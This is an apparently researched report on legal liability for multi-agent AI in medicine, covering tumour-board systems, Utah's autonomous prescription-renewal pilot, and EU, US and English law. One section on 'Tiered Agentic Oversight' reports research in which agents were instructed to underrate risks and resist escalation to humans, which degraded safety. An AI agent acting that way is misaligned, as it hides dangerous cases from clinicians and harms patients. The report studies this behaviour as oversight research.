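Contract terms can also help a developer in court. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Microsoft's terms for its orchestrator similarly put responsibility for any use on the user.

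The AMA represents doctors, and its proposals would, unsurprisingly, reduce their liability. A broad reading of the table protects a doctor whether she follows the software or rejects it, which would leave her little legal reason to check its work. The words "as intended" allow a narrower reading. American device law exempts some decision-support software only if its makers intend doctors to independently review the basis of each recommendation. A doctor who signs without reviewing anything has arguably not used the software as intended, so the protection would not cover her.

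The AMA also wants doctors to keep their authority over AI. AMA policy from June 2026 calls for decision-support tools that give physicians information they can understand and evaluate. Under the AMA's October principle that accountability follows authority, a doctor who keeps the final say must also keep a share of the responsibility, and the October brief leaves her one. The dispute is over how large that share should be when she had the authority to reject a recommendation but no realistic way to discover that it was wrong.

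Bettelheim reports the AMA's concern that an AI system could make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, and that a physician may be unable to verify the inputs. This example is close to the invented case, except that the oncologist could have verified the inputs but had no sign that she needed to.

Doctors appear to care about how responsibility is divided. In an American Medical Association (2026) survey published in March, 81% of physicians used AI professionally, and they ranked clear liability frameworks first among the regulatory actions that would build their trust. 85% wanted a say in decisions about adopting AI. Many of the tools in use summarise research or write notes, so the survey is weak evidence of doctors' views on AI in tumour boards.

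### Clinicians as a "liability sink"

Britain's Medical Protection called for law reform on similar grounds in a June 2026 paper. Phillips (2026) summarises the dilemma it describes in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*. A clinician who rejects an AI output could be accused of negligence if the output turns out to have been appropriate. One who follows an inappropriate output risks becoming the "liability sink", the obvious target for a damages claim, despite having little control over the system and perhaps a limited grasp of how it works.

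The phrase "liability sink" predates the paper and appears in the title of a 2024 *Future Healthcare Journal* article by Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. The underlying idea is older still and comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who called it the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the system, even if that person had little control over what happened.

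A liability sink and a moral crumple zone are slightly different problems. In an NHS hospital, state indemnity normally pays the damages when a doctor is negligent, so her own money is rarely at stake. She still faces the complaint, the internal investigation and possibly the General Medical Council. Making developers pay more of the compensation would help the NHS's finances but might not spare the doctor any of this.

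Phillips, who writes for a firm of patent attorneys, agrees that doctors are in an impossible position if they have neither the time nor the knowledge to assess a tool. She adds that patients have no choice about the tool, and that its provider may be abroad or insolvent when they want to sue. She thinks somebody in the hospital's procurement team surely owes both patient and doctor a duty to assess, understand and monitor the tool. English courts have hardly begun to apply negligence law to medical AI, so no hospital or developer knows what standard a judge would set. Guidance from professional bodies may influence that standard, because courts consider such guidance when deciding what a reasonable doctor should have done.

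### Whether software is a product

Product liability lets a patient focus on the product rather than on anyone's carelessness, which would help when she cannot know how a developer tested its agents. But lawmakers wrote these rules for physical goods.

American law is unsettled on when developers are liable. Maliha and colleagues explain that a developer could be liable for a poor design, a manufacturing defect or a failure to warn about risks. In many states, though, the patient would have to show that a workable alternative design existed. Courts and legislatures have also been reluctant to extend liability to software developers because they want to encourage innovation. Courts have ruled both ways in the few cases on medical software. One dismissed a patient's claims against the maker of a surgical robot because he could not show how its error messages and failure had caused his injuries.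 Another upheld a jury's award against a developer whose software made a catheter keep burning away heart tissue. Maliha and colleagues think this uncertainty can lead patients to pursue clinicians and hospitals instead.

Showing an alternative design is often hard with AI. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School, in remarks that Medical Brief reported, lists this among the barriers patients face, along with getting information about how the product works. It would be fairly easy for the history agent. The alternative is the same agent with an extra line in its output, "EGFR: no result found". A patient's lawyer could run both versions on the same record and show the court the difference.

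England has a clearer gap. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but Medical Protection cites case law that software is not a product under the Act. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, reached a similar position in its draft statement on AI harms, released for consultation in early 2026. In the Taskforce's example, reported by Phillips, the Act would cover AI built into a smart fridge, but standalone AI generally falls outside it.

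Under that distinction, a tumour board's imaging agent would probably count as part of a product if it were sold inside a CT scanner, but probably not if it were connected to the orchestrator over the internet, even though it could harm the patient in the same way. The Law Commission plans to review this area of law. In its draft, the taskforce also defends negligence as a flexible alternative, since a court can examine what each party in the supply chain did and divide the blame. For example, a judge could find that the hospital deployed the agents carelessly and that the developer exaggerated their accuracy. But the patient has to investigate every party before she knows which ones to sue.

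### The European Union's answer

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product, whether it runs on a hospital's own computers or in the cloud, and treats its developer as a manufacturer. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. It covers only products that reach the market or enter service after that date, so an agent already on sale stays under the 1985 rules. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) notes that companies that build AI into medical devices or patient support programmes count as manufacturers under the directive.

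A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The patient still has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but the directive helps her in several ways:

- Disclosure. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence. It can also require the manufacturer to present that evidence in an understandable form, which would matter for a trace of several hundred messages between agents.
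- Presumption of defect. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- Presumption of causation. If she has shown a defect, and her injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes the link.
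- Technical complexity. If she faces excessive difficulty in proving her case even after disclosure, she needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The directive's preamble mentions machine learning as a technology that can create such difficulty.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption, but it cannot reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that someone else, such as the signing doctor, also contributed to the harm. It also cannot use a contract to limit its liability to the patient. Terms like Microsoft's would therefore be no defence against a claim by an injured European patient, though the companies and the hospital could still use contracts to divide the cost among themselves.

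Disclosure is less useful when several organisations run one system, because a manufacturer has to disclose only the evidence it has. If the hospital stores the agents' traces on its own servers, as it might well do for privacy, a disclosure order against the manufacturer would produce design documents and test results but nothing about what happened to the patient.

The directive also does much less about hospitals that merely use AI. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to sue users of AI for negligence, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Claims against a hospital still depend mostly on national law. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* reports that a World Health Organization survey of the wider European region, published in November 2025, found only four countries with liability standards for AI errors.

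### What the hospital owes

Hospitals already have to provide safe equipment and train staff to use it. American courts can also hold a hospital liable for failing to check a doctor's credentials. Maliha and colleagues explain that some lawyers would extend that idea to a hospital that fails to vet an AI system. Their example is an algorithm that recommends blood-pressure treatment and was trained mostly on young, healthy people. Older patients may need different thresholds, so a hospital that serves an elderly population and installs the algorithm unchanged could be liable for any resulting injuries.

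A separate rule, called vicarious liability, makes an employer pay for an employee's negligence even if the employer did nothing wrong. If an emergency doctor misreads the output of a sepsis algorithm that the hospital bought, a court could make the hospital pay, because patients come to the hospital and usually don't choose the doctor. So a hospital may have to pay for a careless sign-off as well as for careless installation.

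The Becker's article, an opinion piece, divides responsibility much as most proposals do. Developers answer for design, data, performance claims and the disclosure of updates. Hospitals answer for choosing a tool, validating it locally, fitting it into daily work, training staff and monitoring the results. Clinicians answer for using the tool appropriately and checking its output in proportion to the risk.

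Local validation is the duty most likely to have prevented the error in the invented case. Cognizant cites an external test in which the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used tool, missed 67% of patients with sepsis. The FDA had not cleared that model, so hospitals had only their own governance to rely on. A hospital installing the history agent could take 50 recent patients and have a nurse or junior doctor compare each timeline with the complete record. If one patient in 20 had an important result in a scan the agent could not open, a random sample of 50 would include at least one such patient about 92% of the time. The sample must come from ordinary records, including those of transferred patients, because a test on only complete records would have missed the problem.

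In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance intended to describe what a responsible hospital does. It published the guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, an organisation of health systems and technology companies. The guidance covers seven areas: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training.

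Voluntary guidance can still matter in court. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a young man broke his leg playing college football and lost part of it after poor treatment. The Illinois Supreme Court let the jury consider accreditation standards, licensing rules and the hospital's own bylaws as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of what the hospital should have done. A patient harmed by AI could use the Joint Commission's guidance in the same way, although it would carry less weight than a standard that hospitals must meet to keep their accreditation. A hospital that adopted the guidance but never monitored its agents might be in a worse legal position than one that never adopted it.

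State legislatures have begun to write some of these duties into law. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that California has enacted a law that will require health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when using clinical AI tools. A right to disagree means little if a hospital gives clinicians only two minutes to use it, so one test of such a law will be whether it covers staffing and meeting times.

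The EU's AI Act is more detailed. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it, understand its limits and override it. According to Cognizant's summary, Article 26 also requires the deployer, in this case the hospital, to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the hospital identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider and the authorities.

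Hospitals have longer to prepare than the original Act allowed. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026), an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. A system that recommends cancer treatment would normally count as a medical device.

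The six-month legal minimum for keeping logs is also short for oncology. In the invented case, eight months pass before anybody opens the scan. A hospital that kept its logs only that long could by then have deleted the only record of which files the history agent opened, unless another law required it to keep them longer. Hospitals would do better to keep the trace for as long as they keep the patient's record.

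### Who produces a system that the hospital assembles?

The rules are easiest to apply when one company sells a finished system. A system installed for a tumour board may combine parts from several suppliers, in which case no single company has sold the whole system.

The EU directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so a hospital that combines the agents itself may be the manufacturer of the combined system. A court might first have to decide whether a public hospital puts software into service "in the course of a commercial activity", as the directive requires. The supplier of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer if the component made the whole product defective and the manufacturer had agreed to its integration. If several parties are liable, the patient can collect the full amount from any one of them, and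 that party can then seek shares from the others.

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also becomes a manufacturer. If a hospital rewrote the history agent's instructions to make its timelines shorter, and the new version stopped listing missing results, the hospital could become liable as a manufacturer.

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company, not the volunteer who wrote it, is liable for its defects. A university that gives away its agents might therefore not be liable under the directive, while the hospital or company that installs them would be. Microsoft is a commercial company, so whether the exclusion covers a code sample it releases to developers would depend on the circumstances.

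Under the AI Act, a hospital that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties. A hospital that used Microsoft's research-only orchestrator to help choose cancer drugs would be changing the system's purpose, and could take on duties it had expected a vendor to carry out. The Act requires providers and most of their component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, but it exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools unless they supply a general-purpose model.

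Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, has proposed a method for dividing responsibility when several companies shape one system. According to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, his paper describes five layers of human choice: the system's objective, training, deployment, user instructions and care after deployment. Hilbert thinks developers remain responsible for known kinds of failure even if they could not have predicted a particular output.

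His layers help with the EGFR case because they direct attention to decisions, whoever made them. Training had little to do with the error. The builder gave the agent the objective of producing an accurate timeline, which it did, but the objective should also have included marking the gaps. At deployment, the hospital connected a text-only agent to a record that contained images. Afterwards, nobody compared the timelines with the records. Unreadable scans are a familiar problem in hospital computing, so neither the builder nor the hospital could easily call the failure unforeseeable.

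The guideline agent treated a missing EGFR result as a negative one. Under the EU directive, courts must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people will use together with the product in question. The builder of a guideline agent knows that another agent will supply its facts and that some of them will be missing, so a patient could argue that an agent that fills the gap with an assumption is itself defective.

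Her options would differ a good deal from place to place:

| Where | Claim against the agent builders | Claim against the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Product claim possible but uncertain; in many states she would need to show a workable safer design | Negligent vetting, training or installation; vicarious liability if the oncologist is an employee |
| England | Probably no strict liability for standalone software; negligence remains possible | Negligence in choosing or running the system; vicarious liability for its doctors |
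| EU, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 | Strict liability if an agent was defective, with disclosure and presumptions to help her | National negligence law, plus strict liability if the hospital counts as the manufacturer |

In all three places she would still have to address whether osimertinib would have changed the outcome, since even the European presumption can be rebutted. Cohen expects defendants in AI cases to blame one another and to have contracts that shift liability. The simplest protection is for the hospital to insist, before the system goes live, that one named organisation accept the producer's role for the whole installation. If no vendor will accept it, the hospital can use that refusal to judge the risk it is taking on.

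### The reply from developers and device makers

Developers have reasonable objections to carrying more of the liability. They never see the patient, usually can't see her record, and don't control how much time the hospital gives doctors to review the output. A model maker is even less involved in her care, since the same model may also be used to write emails for a shipping company. These objections are stronger for the model maker than for the builder of a history agent, who chose a medical purpose and could test the agent on artificial records full of scans, duplicates and missing results.

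Maliha and colleagues accept another objection, that more liability could discourage developers from building useful tools and hospitals from installing them. But developers who face too little liability may release products too early and leave doctors and hospitals with the risk. Hospitals might also be liable either for adopting a system they lacked the expertise to vet or for failing to adopt one that improves care.

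Device makers have concentrated on regulation. The FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework, and AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, wants the agency to keep its current approach to devices that use generative AI. Bettelheim reports that AdvaMed also opposes post-market monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to take charge of monitoring, because the "black box" nature of many systems makes flaws hard to find from outside. Doctors, hospitals and manufacturers have each made proposals that would leave more of the work to others. For a tumour-board system, developers and hospitals should probably share the work, because a developer can watch for changes in the model across all its customers, but only a hospital can compare the output with its own patients' outcomes.

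Some scholars propose compensating patients from a fund, without having to establish who was at fault. Florida, for example, uses fees from doctors and a charge on each birth to compensate certain birth injuries without a conventional lawsuit. Maliha and colleagues suggest that a similar scheme, with a fee for each patient whose care involves an algorithm, might suit systems whose errors nobody can explain. It would compensate patients more reliably than litigation does. However, Florida's programme has produced duplicate lawsuits over who is eligible, and compensation without an investigation gives nobody a reason to find out what went wrong, such as why the report omitted the patient's mutation.

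Brian Anderson, chief executive of the Coalition for Health AI, told a *Newsweek* conference in October 2026 that many health systems and the leading AI laboratories were in a "standoff" over who would control agents and be responsible for them. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports his view that in most American states the health-care provider is still liable. Anderson also said that hospitals were deeply concerned about using agents for high-risk work, and feared in particular that agents might act outside the hospital's protected systems and expose private information. His remarks are one well-connected person's account of private negotiations, and they concern agents in general more than tumour boards.

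Anderson did see a sign of developers taking more responsibility. Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has bought malpractice insurance. An insurer that covers an AI company has to estimate how often the company's product will harm someone, and can charge more if the company refuses to test it. Hospitals could use their purchasing power in a similar way. If a developer wants a hospital to accept liability for an agent, the hospital could reasonably require the means to control it: access to the full trace, notice before the model changes, and the ability to keep using a version it has already tested.

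## The view that responsibility should follow the system's autonomy

A doctor controls nearly everything that matters when an agent types up a consultation, but very little when an agent renews a prescription by itself. People who hold the graded view think no single rule can be fair in both situations. They want the human reviewer to answer for less as the software makes more of the decision, and someone else, usually the organisation that gave the software its autonomy, to answer for the rest. Ideally a doctor would know a system's level of autonomy, and therefore her own share of the responsibility, before she used it.

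### Four levels of autonomy

*The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a four-level scale. Chinese regulators already sort medical AI by risk, algorithm maturity and whether it supports decisions, but Zhang, a legal scholar at Tianjin University, thinks these categories don't help a doctor work out what to tell a patient. Court rulings can be just as vague. When a patient died after robot-assisted surgery for rectal cancer, a Chinese court held the hospital liable for half the damages because of failings in its care, but did not examine what the robot had contributed.

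Under Zhang's rule, a physician's responsibility should rise with the control she keeps over the decision and fall as the algorithm becomes more opaque.

| Level | Zhang's example | What the physician does | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Speech-to-text software for medical records | Makes every decision | The physician, including for a transcription error she fails to correct |
| Advisor | A platform that analyses brain scans for signs of stroke | Reviews the advice and decides | The physician for the decision; the developer for a defect that a proper review would not have revealed |
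| Collaborative | An intensive care system that predicts danger and proposes an intervention | Supervises the process and explains it | The patient for the final choice, after a full explanation; developers and institutions for a sound process |
| Autonomous | A surgical robot that works alone in defined situations | Checks beforehand that it suits the patient, takes over if necessary, audits the logs | Mainly the developer if the AI exceeded what the patient authorised; otherwise mainly the patient |

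Under the graded view, Microsoft's and Oxford's tumour-board systems would be advisors because they only make recommendations. This leads to much the same answer as the General Medical Council's guidance, except that the developer's liability for the missing EGFR result could depend on whether a proper review would have revealed that it was missing.

The difference begins at the collaborative level, where Zhang's scheme is least convincing. In the intensive care example, from Tianjin Haihe Hospital, an infusion pump gives the drug only after a physician has confirmed the plan. The physician therefore has final authority, although Zhang says that physicians at this level no longer do. It is also hard to see how responsibility could pass to an intensive care patient, who may be unconscious.

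Iong (2026), in *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, also ties liability to autonomy but reaches a different conclusion about fully autonomous systems. Iong would keep the treating physician primarily responsible when AI assists her. When AI performs clinical work on its own, the hospital or company that deploys it should be strictly liable for any harm, even if that organisation was not careless. Iong would encourage or require these organisations to carry insurance. Developers would remain liable for defects and would have to monitor their products after sale, much as drug companies watch for side effects.

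Iong's version is better for patients because the organisation, unlike the patient, profits from the automation, can test it, and usually has the money to pay a claim. Zhang's rule would also give hospitals a reason to write very broad authorisations, because the patient would be mainly responsible for anything that went wrong within them. Iong suggests that hospitals could negotiate indemnities from manufacturers to avoid stifling innovation.

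### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is trying out something close to the top level of autonomy. American law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but Utah has a "regulatory sandbox" in which officials can waive state laws for promising AI products. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) gives Doctronic 12 months to test its prescription-renewal software.

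Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes how Doctronic's chatbot renews prescriptions. The patient goes to the company's website and confirms her identity. The chatbot asks about her prescriptions and medical history, then checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a local pharmacy. Otherwise it transfers her to a doctor who works for the company.

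The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that it excludes painkillers, ADHD drugs and injectables. Medical Economics (2026) also lists new diagnoses and drugs that need regular laboratory tests among the exclusions. The software must refer patients to a physician if they report worrying symptoms or if it detects a possible drug interaction.

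Human review decreases in stages. According to Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, a physician checks renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians check every decision afterwards, and then a third phase begins. Becker's Hospital Review instead gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each drug class, after which the AI handles that class by itself. Pharmacists can see which renewals came from the AI and can refer any of them to a Doctronic physician.

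These are small numbers for detecting rare harm. If physicians found no dangerous renewal among the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. After 1,250 patients without one, the upper limit would be about 0.24%, or roughly one patient in 400. That rate might be acceptable for blood pressure tablets, depending on how it compares with doctors' own error rate.

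In July 2026, doctors were still reviewing every refill, the Associated Press reported, although Doctronic expected to switch to full automation soon. The pilot had therefore not yet tested the AI without prior human approval. Doctronic's best-known result, which it reported to regulators, is that its AI matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. But the company reviewed those cases itself, and treating an urgent complaint is a different task from renewing a prescription. The figure also doesn't show how serious the four mismatches were.

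The pilot should produce better evidence. Doctronic must send the state a monthly report of the requests it received, which ones it accepted or denied, and what the supervising physician decided. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) says reviewers analyse each disagreement between the physician and the AI and score its risk. The company must show consistent safety before the second phase begins.

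Doctronic's malpractice insurance holds the AI to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Tanner reports that, according to Brian Anderson, Utah is also considering shared liability. Both are closer to Iong's proposal than to Zhang's, because the company takes on some of the risk instead of the patient. However, Drug Topics (2026) reports that the new prescription carries the name of a Doctronic physician, at least initially, so a patient's lawyer would easily find a human defendant.

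Utah's medical licensing board wants the pilot stopped. Five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversee the pilot. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that he and his colleagues learned of the launch from the news. Eleven members signed a letter to the state. According to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026), the board argued it was best placed to assess the program. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, wrote to the board in June to urge strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

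The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines the dispute over whether Doctronic should need access to the health record kept by the patient's usual provider. It weighs the benefits of access against the information that American prescribers normally have when they renew a drug, which is a fair comparison. But a chatbot that relies on a pharmacy database and the patient's answers may miss anything the patient forgets to mention, just as the history agent in the invented case missed the scan.

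Success in Utah would provide little evidence about tumour boards. Doctronic renews a drug that a clinician has already chosen and that the patient is stable on, whereas a tumour board chooses a treatment for a patient who may not get a second chance. So the Utah software has high autonomy and fairly low risk, while the tumour-board systems have low autonomy and high risk. A sensible version of the graded view would have to account for risk as well as autonomy.

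### Whether a new FDA framework would help

American device law already grades software crudely by autonomy, since it exempts decision-support software only if a professional can review the basis for its advice. Software that renews a prescription without a professional's involvement would presumably fail that test.

Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA told Politico that the matter was outside its remit, and the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

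Bettelheim notes that the framework the FDA is considering for AI-enabled devices would cover only software that counts as a device. If the agency keeps leaving prescribing software to the states, the framework could miss some of the most autonomous products on the market. It could still support the graded view by requiring stronger evidence as autonomy increases. But it would govern what companies may sell, and a patient's claim for compensation would still depend on liability law. Iong likewise criticizes existing federal rules for requiring transparency, validation and monitoring without establishing who is legally responsible for an injury.

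### Agents that supervise other agents

Some researchers want software to do most of the supervising too, and call in a person only when a case needs one. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built such a system, modeled on a hospital hierarchy, with agents in roles such as nurse, physician and specialist.

A recruiting agent selects the roles a case requires, and a router assigns them to three tiers. Each agent then returns a risk level from low to critical, a confidence score between 0 and 1, its written reasoning, and a yes-or-no flag for escalation. A case can move up a tier if any agent raises the flag or the tier's agents jointly recommend escalation. The tier above can reject the case and send it back with comments. A final agent combines all the opinions into one assessment.

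The system has no numerical risk threshold. Agents consider the risk in their written reasoning and set the flag accordingly, so a hospital could not simply choose a cut-off and apply it to every patient. Agents often expressed confidence above 0.9 when they requested human review, usually because they rated the case as high or critical risk, and the requests did not come mainly from uncertain agents.

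Kim and colleagues compared the system with single models and other multi-agent designs on five safety benchmarks. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gave appropriate answers to 64.6% of prompts designed to provoke unsafe medical responses, against 60.6% for the next best method. On a triage benchmark it scored 62.0% against 57.1%. The gains on the other three tests were small. The benchmarks also do not closely resemble tumour-board work. The triage test measures whether the system allocates scarce resources according to a specified ethical attribute, and none of the five requires an agent to compile a patient's history from a messy record.

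The more useful experiments here tested individual tiers, and removing the lowest one reduced safety the most. Putting the most capable models in that tier worked almost as well as using them in every tier. This fits the invented case, in which the first agent made the error that misled the rest. When the researchers told some agents to underrate risks and resist escalation, safety scores fell as the number of such agents rose, though less than in two rival systems.

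In a separate study with clinicians, doctors' feedback raised the system's accuracy in triage scenarios from 40% to 60%. This 20-point gain is four times the system's lead over its nearest rival on the triage benchmark, although the set-ups differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. The gain from feedback is an argument for involving a person fairly often.

Under such a system, human approval covers only the escalated cases. For example, a cancer centre might have 4,000 patients a year and 200 recommendations with a serious error. If the agents escalate 400 cases, including 150 of the wrong ones, and the doctors correct all 150, the other 50 wrong recommendations would still reach patients without a doctor's review. The centre could audit a random 5% of the cases that the agents did not escalate, or 180 cases, but it would expect to find only two or three errors.

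Whoever sets the escalation rule therefore approves thousands of recommendations in advance. That is a much bigger decision than signing one report, so a hospital should record who made it and on what evidence.

Adding tiers of review does not give reviewers more documents, so escalation would not necessarily have helped the patient with the EGFR mutation. The doctor who received her case would have seen the same incomplete timeline.

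### Suing, grading and drifting

Opponents of the graded view point out that nobody can sue or discipline an AI. Richard Anderson, who runs the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, expects courts to carry on as before. "Somewhere in that loop is a human physician, and that physician will be sued," he says in Medical Economics' *'An unstable situation'* (2026). He compares AI with electronic health records, which have led to very few lawsuits against their makers despite doctors' many complaints. Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, object on ethical grounds, arguing that accepting risk and taking responsibility for the outcome are duties that AI cannot assume, however accurate it becomes, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026).

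Iong replies that responsibility can move from the doctor to an organisation without passing to the software. This answers the point about lawsuits if legislators adopt strict liability, though Anderson is probably right about what will happen until they do. Iong's argument only partly answers Parsons and Rodman, because a highly automated service may employ nobody who knew the patient's case and could explain what happened.

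Another difficulty is that a multi-agent system has no single level of autonomy. In Zhang's terms, the history agent looks like a tool because it only restates facts from the record. The guideline agent is an advisor. The orchestrator settles conflicts between agents without asking anyone, so it is autonomous within the system, even though its output is only advice. Physicians bear full responsibility for tools, so grading each agent separately would make the oncologist fully responsible for the history agent's omission, even though it was the error she was least likely to notice.

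Supporters could reply that the hospital should grade the whole system by what the reviewer can realistically check. If she can compare the timeline with the record, the system is advisory. If she has two minutes and no list of unread files, the history agent has in effect decided which facts she considers, and the hospital should treat that part of the work as autonomous.

The level of autonomy can also rise without anyone deciding that it should. Utah's pilot has to meet set conditions before it moves to the next phase, but a tumour board has no such conditions. If the agents' reports are right for months, busy doctors may read them less carefully, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. The system would still officially be an advisor, but nobody would be reviewing its advice.

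A hospital could check for approval without proper review by recording how often doctors change recommendations and by inserting known errors into test cases. If the results were poor, the hospital would have to restore proper review or accept the liability that goes with an autonomous system. A doctor should not be able to reduce her own responsibility by no longer reading the recommendations, so her share should depend on the time and information the hospital gave her. If she had enough of both and still signed without reading, she should be held responsible.

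### The facts in dispute

The three views rest on different assumptions about how these systems and their reviewers perform. Evidence on the following questions would favour some views over others.

| Question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Do the systems recommend the right treatment reliably? | The graded view has a case for reducing human review | Every recommendation needs a competent human check, whoever is liable |
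| Does agreement among agents show that a recommendation is right? | Supervising agents could replace some human checks | More agents add little protection, and people must check the record itself |
| Can a person check the agents' reasoning? | It is fairer to hold the signing clinician responsible | She can answer for the conclusion, but developers and hospitals must answer for how the system reached it |
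| Do clinicians catch the errors they review? | Sign-off protects patients, which supports making the signer responsible | Sign-off mostly assigns blame, which supports moving responsibility to developers and hospitals |
| Can investigators trace harm to a particular party? | Courts can make that party pay | Patients need strict liability for the deployer, or a compensation fund |

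## How tumour-board and similar systems have been tested

It is still hard to say whether these systems reliably recommend the right treatment, partly because researchers have often tested whether agents can summarise a patient's record instead. Summaries are easier to check, since anyone with the record can show that a summary gives the wrong cancer stage. There is no definitive answer to check a treatment recommendation against, so researchers compare it with a human board's decision, a guideline or an expert's opinion, any of which can be wrong.

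A good score for summaries is therefore weak evidence that the recommendations are good, but a bad score is more informative because the later agents work from the summary.

### Scoring a summary fact by fact

Microsoft's own test of its orchestrator covers only the history agent. Two summaries can give the same facts in different words, or use nearly the same words and differ on the one fact that matters. Blondeel and colleagues therefore built a scoring method called TBFact, which compares facts instead of wording. It is a form of LLM-as-a-judge, in which one language model scores the output of another system. TBFact works in four steps:

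1. The judge breaks the agent's summary and a clinician's reference summary into short factual claims.
2. It rates the importance of each claim to a tumour board as high, medium or low.
3. It decides whether the other summary supports each claim fully (1 point), partly (half a point) or not at all.
4. It sorts the failures into omissions and unsupported claims.

Recall is the share of the clinician's facts that the agent's summary contains. Precision is the share of the agent's facts that the clinician's summary contains. Suppose that a clinician who knew about the EGFR mutation had written the reference summary for the invented patient:

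| Fact in the clinician's summary | What the agent wrote | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Stage III non-small-cell lung cancer | The same | 1 |
| Surgeons cannot remove the tumour | The same | 1 |
| Finished chemotherapy and radiation in March | Finished chemotherapy and radiation, no date | 0.5 |
| EGFR mutation | Nothing | 0 |
| Well enough for further treatment | The same | 1 |

Recall is 3.5 out of 5, or 0.70. If the agent wrote eight facts and four of them are in the clinician's summary, precision is 4 out of 8, or 0.50. The undated fact gets full credit for precision because the clinician's version supports everything in it. The four facts that aren't in the summary may still be true, such as a knee operation the clinician didn't think worth mentioning. The agent loses one point for omitting the fact that would change her treatment, the same as for any other omission.

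Blondeel and colleagues ran the test on 71 patients from molecular tumour boards, which focus on the genetics of a tumour. For high-importance facts, the agent's recall was 0.84, or 0.94 if partial matches count as captures. The paper calls 0.84 the strict figure but also gives partial matches half a point, so the agent captured either 84% of these facts completely and 10% partly, or about 74% completely and 20% partly. Either way, it missed about 6% altogether, roughly 49 of the 816.

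Precision was lower, at 0.62 for high-importance facts and 0.45 overall. The agent wrote about 61 facts per patient, compared with about 22 in the reference summaries. But a separate check found that patients' notes supported 96.3% of what it wrote, and most of the rest was inferred from several notes, for example that a patient had had multiple operations. Extra facts are less harmful than false ones, but a board with two minutes per patient could easily overlook an important fact among 61.

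The agent's recall on high-importance facts depended heavily on its prompt. Recall was 0.66 with a generic prompt and 0.84 with one that told the agent to work chronologically and to put biomarkers, treatments and responses first. A hospital that rewrites the prompt therefore can't assume that Microsoft's score still applies.

The judge also makes mistakes. Medically trained annotators agreed with 88% of its decisions about whether one text supported a fact. Its ratings of importance exactly matched theirs only 60% of the time, though the annotators did not agree with one another much more often. The headline figures cover only the facts that the judge rated as highly important. Blondeel and colleagues advise readers to treat the scores as a rough guide and to pair them with human checks.

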